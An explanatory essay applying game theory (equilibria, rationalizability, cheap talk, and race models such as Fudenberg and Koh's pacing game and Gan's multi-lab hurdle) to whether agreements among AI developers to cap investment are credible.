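# Whether agreements to cap AI investment are credible when a race has several equilibria

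## The question and the game theory it needs

Frontier AI developers are the firms and states that build the most capable AI systems. They compete by investing in computing power (compute) and in research that makes their systems more capable, and each invests partly because the others do. An agreement to cap investment is an understanding that each developer will keep this spending under a common limit. Even a developer that cares only about its own profit and survival may prefer a world in which everyone holds back to one in which everyone races, because a disaster from a system built in a hurry would hurt it too. But it may also prefer racing to being the only one that holds back.

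Proposals for caps became fairly concrete in late 2026. Two months after the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace, which *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described as a break with years of feuding, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed "common limits" on development. Developers would commit not to cross these limits until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. Pachocki gave neither an initial limit nor a starting date (Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project, suggests a 15% cap on the compute that goes into capabilities research, with independent auditors checking what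 each company discloses. In its illustration of such a shift, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers.

Suppose a developer and its rivals have all promised to keep to a cap of this sort. What the developer should do with its own compute depends on whether it believes the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe the worry that each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. The rivals are in the same position, so to judge whether they will keep their promises, the developer has to consider, among other things, whether they expect it to keep its own. Do the promises give any of them a reason to expect the others to comply?

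### Three developers, two choices

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A *strategy* is a course of action open to a player. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player overall. An AI developer's payoff would reflect its profit, its standing, and its own exposure to a catastrophe.

The running example has three identical developers. Each has two strategies, to cap (stay within the limit) or to race (invest above it), and chooses once without seeing the others' choices. Its payoff depends on its own choice and on how many of its two rivals cap.

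| The developer's choice | Both rivals cap | One rival caps | Neither rival caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 6 | 4 |

If everyone else caps, a developer that races gains a lead but brings back a danger that it shares, and on balance racing is slightly worse than capping (8 against 9). If anyone else races, the danger exists anyway, and a developer that caps only falls behind. Each developer does better the more its rivals cap, whether it caps or races itself.

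A *belief* is the probability that a player gives to each thing the others might do. A *best response* is a strategy that yields the highest expected payoff given a belief. If a developer thinks it 90% likely that both rivals will cap and 10% likely that both will race, capping yields an expected payoff of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 and racing yields 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6, so capping is the best response. If it thinks the two outcomes equally likely, capping yields 4.5 and racing yields 6, so racing is the best response even though the developer's payoffs for each outcome are the same.

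A player with a *dominant strategy*, one that does better than every alternative whatever the others do, does not need to predict their choices. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Susan and Roberto, who each choose between high and low effort in a joint enterprise. If both work hard, each gets 7, and if both slack, each gets 6. If only one works hard, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Slacking is Susan's dominant strategy because it pays her more whether Roberto works (8 against 7) or slacks (6 against 5). In the three-developer game, neither strategy is dominant.

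A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The three-developer game has two, leaving aside strategies that involve tossing a coin:

- All three cap. Each gets 9, and a developer that switched to racing would get 8.
- All three race. Each gets 4, and a developer that switched to capping would get 0.

The in-between cases are unstable. If two cap and one races, each of those two gets 3 but could get 6 by racing. If only one caps, it gets 0 but could get 4 by racing.

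All three developers prefer the equilibrium in which they cap, which gives each of them 9 instead of 4. Economists call the two equilibria *Pareto-ranked* because one is better for everybody. The definition of equilibrium doesn't guarantee that rational developers will end up in the better one. Aumann and Sorin (1989) discuss a game even more favourable to coordination, in which two players get 2 each if they coordinate on one option, 1 each if they coordinate on the other, and nothing otherwise. They write that it seems obvious the players should go for the 2s, yet the pair of choices that yields 1 each is "a perfectly good equilibrium".

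Nash equilibrium also takes a good deal for granted. Each developer has to be right about what the others will do, and nothing so far explains how it would come to be right. *Rationalizability*, a concept that Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced separately in 1984, does without this assumption. It works by elimination. Begin with all the strategies and remove any that is not a best response to any belief at all. Each player can work out that its rivals will not use the removed strategies, so beliefs that give those strategies any weight must go too. Then remove whatever is no longer a best response to any remaining belief, and carry on until there is nothing left to remove. The strategies that survive are rationalizable. As the economist Ambrus (2006), in *Coalitional Rationalizability*, notes, a strategy fails the test exactly when some other strategy, or some random mixture of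 strategies, does strictly better whatever the others choose. (This assumes that a player may believe its rivals' choices to be correlated.)

For an example with two rounds, suppose two of the three developers had different payoffs, so that capping always gave them a higher payoff than racing. The first round removes racing for those two. The third developer, with the payoffs in the table, then faces only rivals that cap. It gets 8 from racing and 9 from capping, so the second round removes racing for it too.

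When all three developers have the original payoffs, neither strategy is eliminated, because capping is a best response for a developer that expects its rivals to cap and racing is a best response for one that expects them to race. Rationalizability therefore allows outcomes other than the two equilibria. For example, two developers might cap because each trusts the others to cap, while the third races because it doesn't trust them. The two that cap then get 3 each and the third gets 8. All three have reasoned correctly from their expectations, but the two that capped were wrong about what the third would do.

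Both concepts apply to players one at a time. Ambrus's own concept, coalitional rationalizability, lets groups of players rule out strategies together, which may well matter when all three developers have the same favorite outcome.

### Announcing, agreeing and committing

The obvious remedy for wrong guesses is to talk. *Cheap talk*, in Farrell and Rabin's definition, consists of "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect the listener's beliefs. It can work very well. In another of their examples, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one by the railroad station. If Susan says she is going to the second restaurant, Roberto can't check this, but he will believe her and go there. She has no reason to mislead him, and once she thinks he believes her, she has every reason to go where she said.

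Public discussion of AI slowdowns tends to run together three things that work in different ways.

An *announced intention* is one developer's statement of what it will do. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was delaying pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Anthropic asked for no promise in return, and it can change its mind.

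A *pre-play agreement* is an understanding that several developers reach before they choose and that no court or outside party enforces. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is one. President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed it, and Trump described it as "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The accord covers oversight and self-regulation but does not limit investment. Pachocki's common limits are so far only a proposal, but they would be a pre-play agreement about a cap if other developers agreed to them and no authority enforced them.

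A *binding commitment* changes the game by removing a strategy or lowering its payoff. Suppose a law imposed a fine worth 5 units of payoff on any developer that raced. Racing would then yield 3, 1 or −1 instead of 8, 6 or 4. Capping would be dominant, and no developer would need to trust another. UA.News reported that Amodei, in the essay announcing the delay, argued that only legislation could secure widespread compliance. Independent audits, such as those Larsen and Dean propose, fall somewhat short of a binding commitment. They would make developers' claims more credible by letting developers check them, but an audit alone does not lower the payoff from racing.

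Credibility is hardest to judge for pre-play agreements. A sufficient penalty, where one is in force, largely settles whether a cap is credible, and a lone announcement does not depend on anyone else's word. An agreement without enforcement can work only by changing what the developers expect of one another.

An agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party does best to keep it when it expects the others to keep it. Ambrus uses the word in this sense, and Farrell and Rabin call a promise with the corresponding property "self-committing". An agreement by all three developers to cap is self-enforcing, since a developer that expects the others to cap gets 9 by capping and 8 by racing. An agreement by all three to race is also self-enforcing, since a developer that expects the others to race gets 4 by racing and 0 by capping. Calling an agreement self-enforcing therefore means that a developer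 would keep it if it expected the others to, but not that it does or should expect this.

An agreement is *credible* if it is self-enforcing and the parties also have good reason to expect the others to keep it. The second condition is harder to meet. A developer that doubts its rivals and has privately decided to race would still like them to cap, because it gets 8 if both do and only 4 if neither does. So it will promise to cap and urge them to do the same, just as an honest developer would. Susan's remark about the restaurant was different, because she had nothing to gain by sending Roberto to the wrong place. The game theorist Robert Aumann based an objection on this difference in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), where he used "self-enforcing" in a stronger sense than the one adopted here. Farrell and Rabin take the objection seriously but suspect that talk would still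 help.

### When no promise can help

All of this assumes that each developer gets 9 when all three cap. If that payoff is 7 and the others stay the same, a developer whose rivals both cap gets 8 by racing and 7 by capping. Racing was already better when only one rival caps (6 against 3) and when neither does (4 against 0), so it is now dominant. The only equilibrium is for all three to race and get 4 each, though all three would prefer the 7 they would get if they all capped.

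This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, the same one Susan and Roberto face at work. Susan can announce that she will work hard and expects Roberto to do the same. But she would want him to work hard whatever she was planning, and she has no incentive to follow through. Even if he believed her, he would do better to slack. The developers have the same incentives, so no agreement to cap investment is self-enforcing in this version of the game, and the question of credibility does not arise.

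People often describe the AI race in these terms. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the view of those who want their country to race as a prisoner's dilemma between two powers. Each power gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other side gets 0. They then argue that racing is riskier and a lead less valuable than this view allows, so they reduce the lone racer's payoff to 3 and the payoff from mutual racing to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. That is correct on the strict definition used here, but a power that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if the other side races. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only because a power gets 3 whether or not it races when the other side holds back. The three-developer game makes the stronger assumption that a developer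 strictly prefers to cap if all its rivals cap.

Financial payoffs alone do not settle the question either. Farrell and Rabin mention studies in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes behaved as if they wanted to cooperate so long as the other player did. Their real payoffs, unlike the monetary ones, were apparently not those of a prisoner's dilemma.

The numbers in the three-developer game are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Real developers differ in size, choose repeatedly, have more than two options, and may not agree on what counts as capping. Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a small unit of text). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, so a naive comparison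 would put Anthropic closer to any fixed limit.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise readers to put little weight on the numbers in their matrices beyond the order of the payoffs. That order is enough to find the equilibria discussed here, but not to determine how much trust an agreement needs. Changing the payoff for a developer that caps alone from 0 to −20 preserves the order and both equilibria. But a developer that sees a 90% chance that both rivals will cap and a 10% chance that both will race then expects 6.1 from capping and 7.6 from racing, so it races.

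## When a race between developers has several equilibria

The three-developer game assumes that a developer does slightly better by capping its investment when its rivals cap theirs. Several models of AI races instead derive the payoffs from the prize for being first, the risk of a disaster that hits everyone, the speed of safety research and the rate at which developers discount the future. Restraint and racing are both equilibria in some of these models, but racing is the only equilibrium in others.

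### The prize for being first

Most of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each team has a capability, which is how quickly it could build transformative AI without the precautions that slow it down. The team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, and a disaster is more likely the less safety the winner chose. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is *enmity*. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe win.

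Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and a safety level of 0.6 means a 60% chance of avoiding disaster. With e = 1, the team behind gets nothing by losing, so it will cut its own safety to overtake the leader whenever it can do so and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. It can do this if the leader's safety is above 0.2. The leader therefore can't go above 0.2 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.5, the leader can go up to 0.4, because the other team then gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by losing and would have to drop its own safety below 0.2 to win. The leader can choose full safety without being overtaken only if its lead is at least e.

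Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, more surprisingly, that better information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. *AI arms race*, a discussion of their paper on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that teams in the model choose a safety level once and keep it, whereas the leaders of a real lab might raise it sharply if they came to believe that their next project could be catastrophic. For caps, it matters more that the model assigns a value of 0 both to disaster and to losing to a bitter enemy, so a team about to lose to such an enemy would be no worse off in a disaster.

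In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which each firm divides a budget between speed and safety once and for all. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of doom given that AGI arrives is higher.

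Their model also has a critical market size. Each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer firms than this, but when there are more, the expected value is negative and the firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a firm may as well try to win because the others are racing and a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it had taken part.

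Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom only when the number of firms is above the critical size. Below that size, extra resources lower the risk, perhaps because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. A cap on all of a developer's spending could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap is less exposed to this problem because it covers only capabilities research.

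In this model, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower does better than one that only wants a slower race. Its competitors slow down in response, and everyone may end up better off. But this requires a binding commitment, which a pre-play agreement doesn't provide.

A firm can also gain by letting a rival go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may deploy too early because they want to get ahead, or wait too long because they want to learn from a rival's experiment. Deploying too early becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more similar.

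### A race against a moving safety threshold

In all the models so far, firms can't respond when they see a rival speed up. Fudenberg and Koh let two developers adjust their speed at every moment. Each picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the running total of the speeds it has chosen. The *capability frontier* is the leading developer's capability. The *safety threshold* represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness. It rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a developer that keeps racing will eventually pass it.

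There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at a *hazard rate*, a probability per unit of time. This rate may jump as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold, and it never falls as the frontier moves further above it. A disaster ends both developers' profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh leave out every other harm, and they note that developers who also cared about losses to society would be easier to slow down. If existing systems are above the threshold when developers pause, the hazard continues until safety catches up.

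Before any disaster, developer 1 earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₁ is its own capability and A₂ is its rival's. Its profit rises with its own capability at the proportional rate α and falls with its rival's at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both developers' profits grow when they advance at the same speed, at a proportional rate of α − β times that speed. Developers discount future profits at the rate r.

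Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing this game:

- In the *racing profile*, both developers go at full speed whatever happens.
- In the *pacing profile*, developers that are tied at the safety threshold advance at speed g, so they keep level with it. If they are tied a little above it, they pause until it catches up. A developer that is behind races to close the gap, while the leader chooses the best moment to stop and wait.

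Pacing of this kind amounts to a cap that rises as safety work advances. To count as an equilibrium here, a profile has to be optimal for each developer from every position, including positions that play would never reach. (Fudenberg and Koh also require speeds to depend only on the current capabilities and threshold, which makes it a *Markov perfect equilibrium*.) They find three regions:

| Effective hazard | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
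|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Not sustainable from a tie at the threshold |
| Between the two cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the effective hazard equals that rate.

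The lower cutoff is the hazard at which developers do equally well by pacing together or racing together. Pacing reduces their speed by 1 − g, which lowers each developer's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β), but it avoids the hazard. If α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, with time measured in years, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Developers tied at the threshold then both prefer pacing together once the hazard exceeds 0.1 a year, which is about a 9.5% chance of disaster in the first year.

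Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and r = 0.3. Two developers that pace forever each get a payoff of 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5, measured in years of their initial profit. If they race forever, each gets 1/(0.1 + hazard), which is 6.7 at a hazard of 0.05, 5 at 0.1 and 4 at 0.15.

### Why both sides may race when both would rather pace

At a hazard of 0.15, then, each developer loses a fifth of its payoff because they race. Racing can still persist, because a developer that is tied with its rival at the threshold and is sure the rival will race does worse by holding back. If it keeps to speed g, the rival moves ahead, becomes the frontier and crosses the threshold anyway. The hazard is the same, but the cautious developer has fallen behind, and its payoff drops from 4 to 2.

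The payoffs below are for a simpler game in which each developer chooses at the start to pace or race forever and can't react to the other. They come from the same profit formula and numbers.

| Choices | Payoff at hazard 0.15 | Payoff at hazard 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 5 | 5 |
| It races, the rival paces | 10 | 4 |
| Both race | 4 | 2.5 |
| It paces, the rival races | 2 | 1.5 |

At a hazard of 0.30, this game has the same structure as the three-developer game. Pacing is the best response to a rival that paces (5 against 4), and racing is the best response to a rival that races (2.5 against 1.5). At 0.15, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer would get 10 by racing against a rival that kept pacing.

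Pacing is still an equilibrium at a danger level of 0.15 in Fudenberg and Koh's game because the rival sees a breach at once and starts racing too. A developer that breaks away would get 10 if its rival kept pacing, but it gets only 4 when the rival races, which is less than the 5 it gets from pacing. Restraint at moderate levels of danger therefore depends on the rival responding quickly. The danger must exceed (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 here, before a developer would regret racing even if its rival never responded.

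The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β. If a rival's progress did a developer no harm, β would be zero and the cutoffs would be equal. A wider gap means more situations in which the same two developers might either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Shared danger can weaken the racing equilibrium because a developer with a small lead controls the frontier and can, on its own, hold it at the safety threshold while its rival catches up. Waiting creates a safe interval but gives up the lead. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0 and an effective hazard of 0.9. Against a rival that always races, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it waits for the rival and 0.3448, about 1.5% more, if it races immediately. Above the upper cutoff, the leader prefers to wait for a while, so racing in every position is no longer an equilibrium.

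A developer that is tied with its rival can therefore ease off and let the rival take the lead. If the hazard is high enough, the rival will then have its own reasons to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster across all equilibria with credible threats. The bound holds if developers discount the future heavily enough, safety advances at more than half the racing speed, and each developer can see what the other is doing.

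### Safety progress, patience and a late start

Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs in the example from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.02 and 0.05, because a developer that races gains little ground over one that paces. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, the racing equilibrium survives even when safety advances almost as fast as developers can race.

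Patience helps only when the hazard rises with the distance covered, because the later stages of a race are then the most dangerous and developers that discount the future less give those stages more weight. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate changes all the payoffs but neither cutoff.

The fixed speed of safety progress is one of the model's weaker assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of risk evaluation, which tells a developer when to hold back. If competition keeps anyone from holding back, those evaluations lose much of their value. They add that racing leaves less time to do safety research with AI systems of any given capability. If they are right, racing may slow safety progress as well as outpace it, and the model makes racing look better than it is.

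Where the developers start also matters. If they are already well above the threshold, they have to forgo growth and remain exposed to disaster while they wait for safety to catch up. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, two tied developers prefer a joint pause to racing only if safety can catch up within about a year. So an agreement to pace can come too late to be self-enforcing, even between developers that would have kept it earlier.

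Developers don't always prefer the safest agreement, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard and the discount rate are low enough relative to α, both developers do better in another equilibrium than they do by pacing. In that equilibrium they take turns at risky development, and each tolerates the other's turn in order to get its own.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers may be unable to reply immediately when a rival starts racing, because rivals use their newest models internally before releasing them, and little may be known about these models outside the company until then. Fudenberg and Koh add a *deployment lag* L, the time between when a developer builds a system and when that system becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A developer that secretly races for that long builds a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even after its rival finds out and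 starts racing too.

With the earlier numbers and a hazard of 0.15, the payoff from racing in secret is 10 − 6e^(−0.1L), where L is the lag in years. Without a lag, this payoff is 4, which is less than the 5 from pacing. It rises to 5 at a lag of about 1.8 years, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium if the lag is longer. At a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium only for lags up to about four months.

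These durations depend on made-up parameters, but the pattern is general. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with any lag. Above the upper one it can survive any lag, because a developer has no wish to race ahead of a rival that paces. In between there is a maximum lag, and developers can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, could do this by tracking research inside a company. (Their earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* examines the speed of monitoring in a race where stopping is irreversible.)

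Transparency alone doesn't eliminate the bad equilibrium, because joint racing is also an equilibrium outcome for every positive lag, however high the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh use ordinary Nash equilibrium for this result. This is a weaker test than the one behind the three regions because it doesn't require racing to still be sensible in positions that never arise. Still, a developer that expects its rival to race in secret cannot make the world safe by slowing down.

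### Papers in which racing always wins

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. A *structural tragedy*, in Dasdan's framework, has five conditions:

- There are several independent actors.
- Each has two options, one of which harms the others.
- The harmful option pays more whatever the others do.
- Everyone would be better off if all of them held back.
- Agreements are hard to enforce.

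Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five conditions, so racing is the only equilibrium. But the third condition is already that racing is dominant. If it holds, no promise to cap investment is self-enforcing, whether or not the other four hold. It is unclear whether racing is still dominant when a developer that races might bring a disaster on itself.

Dasdan's empirical example is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. The example is good evidence that competition can overwhelm good intentions, but weaker evidence that racing is a dominant strategy in AI, since an army that builds more drones doesn't expose itself to a disaster that would destroy both sides. Dasdan also argues that repeated dealings can't sustain cooperation in AI, because that would require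 patient players, indefinite repetition and perfect observation of what everyone does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, developers observe each other accurately but late, and pacing can survive the delay if it is short enough.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, does include a disaster that hits both players, and finds that its size makes no difference to the race. Two players can each deploy AGI. It will be safe with probability π and then has a value V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and, if the winner takes everything, gets the whole value. The payoffs are:

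- First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- The other player: −(1 − π)D

If π = 0.5, V = 100, D = 100 and I = 10, the player that deploys expects 50 − 50 − 10 = −10 and the other expects −50. Deploying has a negative expected payoff, but it is still better than letting the rival deploy. If D is 1,000, the payoffs are −460 and −500. The advantage of going first is still 40, because the catastrophe term appears in both payoffs and cancels out. Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It runs from V = 20 to V = 120 when D is 100, and extends to V = 1,020 when D is 1,000.

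Disagreement about safety makes this worse. If a player thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, it expects to gain an extra 0.1 × D from going first, so the player most afraid of a catastrophe may be the keenest to deploy. Both players can reason this way, although they can't both be right about whose system is safer.

Tan's arithmetic is correct, but the −50 is the payoff for waiting *while the other player deploys*. If neither deploys, there is no catastrophe and each gets 0, which is better than −10. Tan recognizes this and contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where a player that waits can expect to survive and a worse catastrophe does make a first strike less attractive. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose whether to cooperate before any race begins. In that model, if misaligned AGI would be harmful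 enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so each player should take the other's acceleration for granted.

### States that might choose a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each decide whether to race toward artificial superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to the value of a safe win, which is set at 1. Unlike Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, it allows catastrophe to be worse than losing the race.

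A simplified version of their game shows what this changes. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races while the other pauses always wins. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause gets 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 2.3, so a moratorium is then an equilibrium. But if the other state races, the expected cost of catastrophe is 0.15C whether or not a state joins in, and joining in adds an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.425. Racing is therefore also an equilibrium, however large C is. The cost of catastrophe cancels out of the decision to join a race, as it does in Tan's model, but it can still deter a state from breaking a moratorium that the other is keeping.

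Roussel and colleagues' full model includes a capability gap between the states and uncertainty about who would win, which together produce four "worlds". In *Trust*, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In *Preemption*, which arises when the states are nearly equal in capability and the harm from a catastrophe isn't large enough to deter a race, only a mutual race is stable. In *Safe Harmony*, pausing is rational for both states. In *Subversion*, the leading state prefers to pause, but the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is feasible.

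Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly perceive the danger, citing open letters, statements by researchers and opinion polls. This evidence shows that many people are worried, but it is a much weaker guide to how governments would weigh a risk of catastrophe against losing to a rival. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is similarly cautious. He finds that in a one-shot game the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would give the highest growth. New weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes make things worse. Conditions for cooperation perhaps emerge, but only when he adds cumulative existential risks.

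These papers differ on what a developer can assume about its rival. Tan assumes that the rival will race anyway, and Dasdan assumes that racing is always the better choice, whatever the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh, like Roussel and colleagues, also consider a rival that holds back, and find that a developer may then lose more than it gains by racing. The papers disagree much less about a rival that is certain to race. In that case, the prospect of a shared disaster gives a developer little reason to hold back, unless the danger is very high or the developer can reduce it alone. None of these results settles how much a developer must doubt that its rival will hold back before racing becomes the better choice.

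### More than two developers

Fudenberg and Koh, Tan, Root, and Roussel and colleagues all study two players, so each player has one rival, who either holds back or doesn't. With three players, one rival may hold back while the other races. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the most capable system. If that were also true with more players, a single developer racing past the threshold would expose everyone to the same danger as if all had raced, even if the others held back.

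*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among any number of labs. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capabilities research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching the end of this period earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

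A lab accepts another month of delay if that month reduces the hazard by enough, and Gan calls the amount required a *hurdle*. Under a common rule for all labs the hurdle is r, the monthly discount rate, because the prize goes to one lab or another however slowly they all move. For a lab that chooses alone it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own 1/N of the harm from going faster. The second term is there because a lab that speeds up takes winning odds from its rivals. With three labs, the hurdle is 8.25% a month, of which discounting supplies 0.25, the hazard that falls on other labs 0.5 and the contest for the prize 7.5.

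| | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capabilities research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

None of these figures is a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets κ so that three labs choose the 50% that the calibration assumes. The effect of adding labs also depends on how much each one contributes to the industry's hazard. The table assumes that each lab's contribution shrinks as the number of labs grows. If each contributes a fixed amount instead, labs don't necessarily race harder when there are more of them, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

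The common rule is not an equilibrium in this model. Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to adopt it would not hold, because every lab would gain by speeding up again. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh, because Gan's labs choose once and can't respond to a breach. They resemble the two developers at a hazard of 0.15 who had to pace or race forever, for whom racing was also dominant.

Gan also finds that one lab's restraint does not always spread to others. If one lab in a symmetric race slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of labs. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The multiple is zero for two labs, so any prize is large enough, but it is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five. Two-player models may therefore overstate how readily restraint would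 spread in a larger industry.

It is still unclear what happens when three or more developers can observe and respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows such responses but has only two developers, while Gan's allows any number of labs but assumes they are identical and never react. Whether the region with two equilibria grows or shrinks as developers join would depend, among other things, on who responds when one developer stops holding back and on whether the rest continue to do so.

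## Coalitional rationalizability applied to a cap

Several of these models don't determine whether the developers will all hold back or all race, and neither does ordinary rationalizability. Ambrus's coalitional rationalizability lets groups, as well as individuals, remove strategies. In the three-developer game, this eliminates racing even if no developer has promised anything.

### Agreements that rule strategies out

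Ambrus studies agreements in which the members of a group all avoid certain strategies but stay free to choose among the rest. He calls such an agreement a *restriction*. It is looser than an ordinary agreement, which usually specifies what each party will do. He calls any group of players a *coalition*, including a single player or everyone in the game.

Begin with the strategies that the players still regard as possible, which at the start means all of them. A restriction by a group is *supported* if it meets two conditions:

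- It removes strategies only from the group's own members.
- Every member expects a strictly higher payoff when the rest of the group keeps to the restriction than it could ever expect when it would want to play a removed strategy.

The payoff condition is the hardest to meet. It compares two sets of beliefs that a member could hold. In the first set, the member would want to break the restriction because its best response is a removed strategy. In the second, the rest of the group keeps to the restriction. Each belief has an expected payoff, which is what the member would get by responding to it as well as possible. For every member, the highest payoff in the first set must be lower than the lowest payoff in the second. If there are players outside the group, the comparison is only between beliefs that agree about what those outsiders will do.

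### Why racing drops out of the three-developer game

No published paper appears to apply this concept to an AI race, so the application here is original.

Take the restriction in which all three developers give up racing. A developer that believes the others will keep to it expects 9. It would want to race only if it doubted its rivals enough. Write p for the probability it gives to both rivals capping, q for exactly one of them capping, and s for neither. Capping yields 9p + 3q and racing yields 8p + 6q + 4s, so racing is a best response when

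3q + 4s ≥ p.

Among the beliefs that satisfy this, racing has its highest expected payoff when p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, where both strategies yield 7.5. So a developer that wants to race cannot expect more than 7.5, but it gets 9 if all three keep the cap. Because the developers are identical, the cap is a supported restriction for the group of all three. The first round therefore eliminates racing, and the only remaining outcome is that all three cap.

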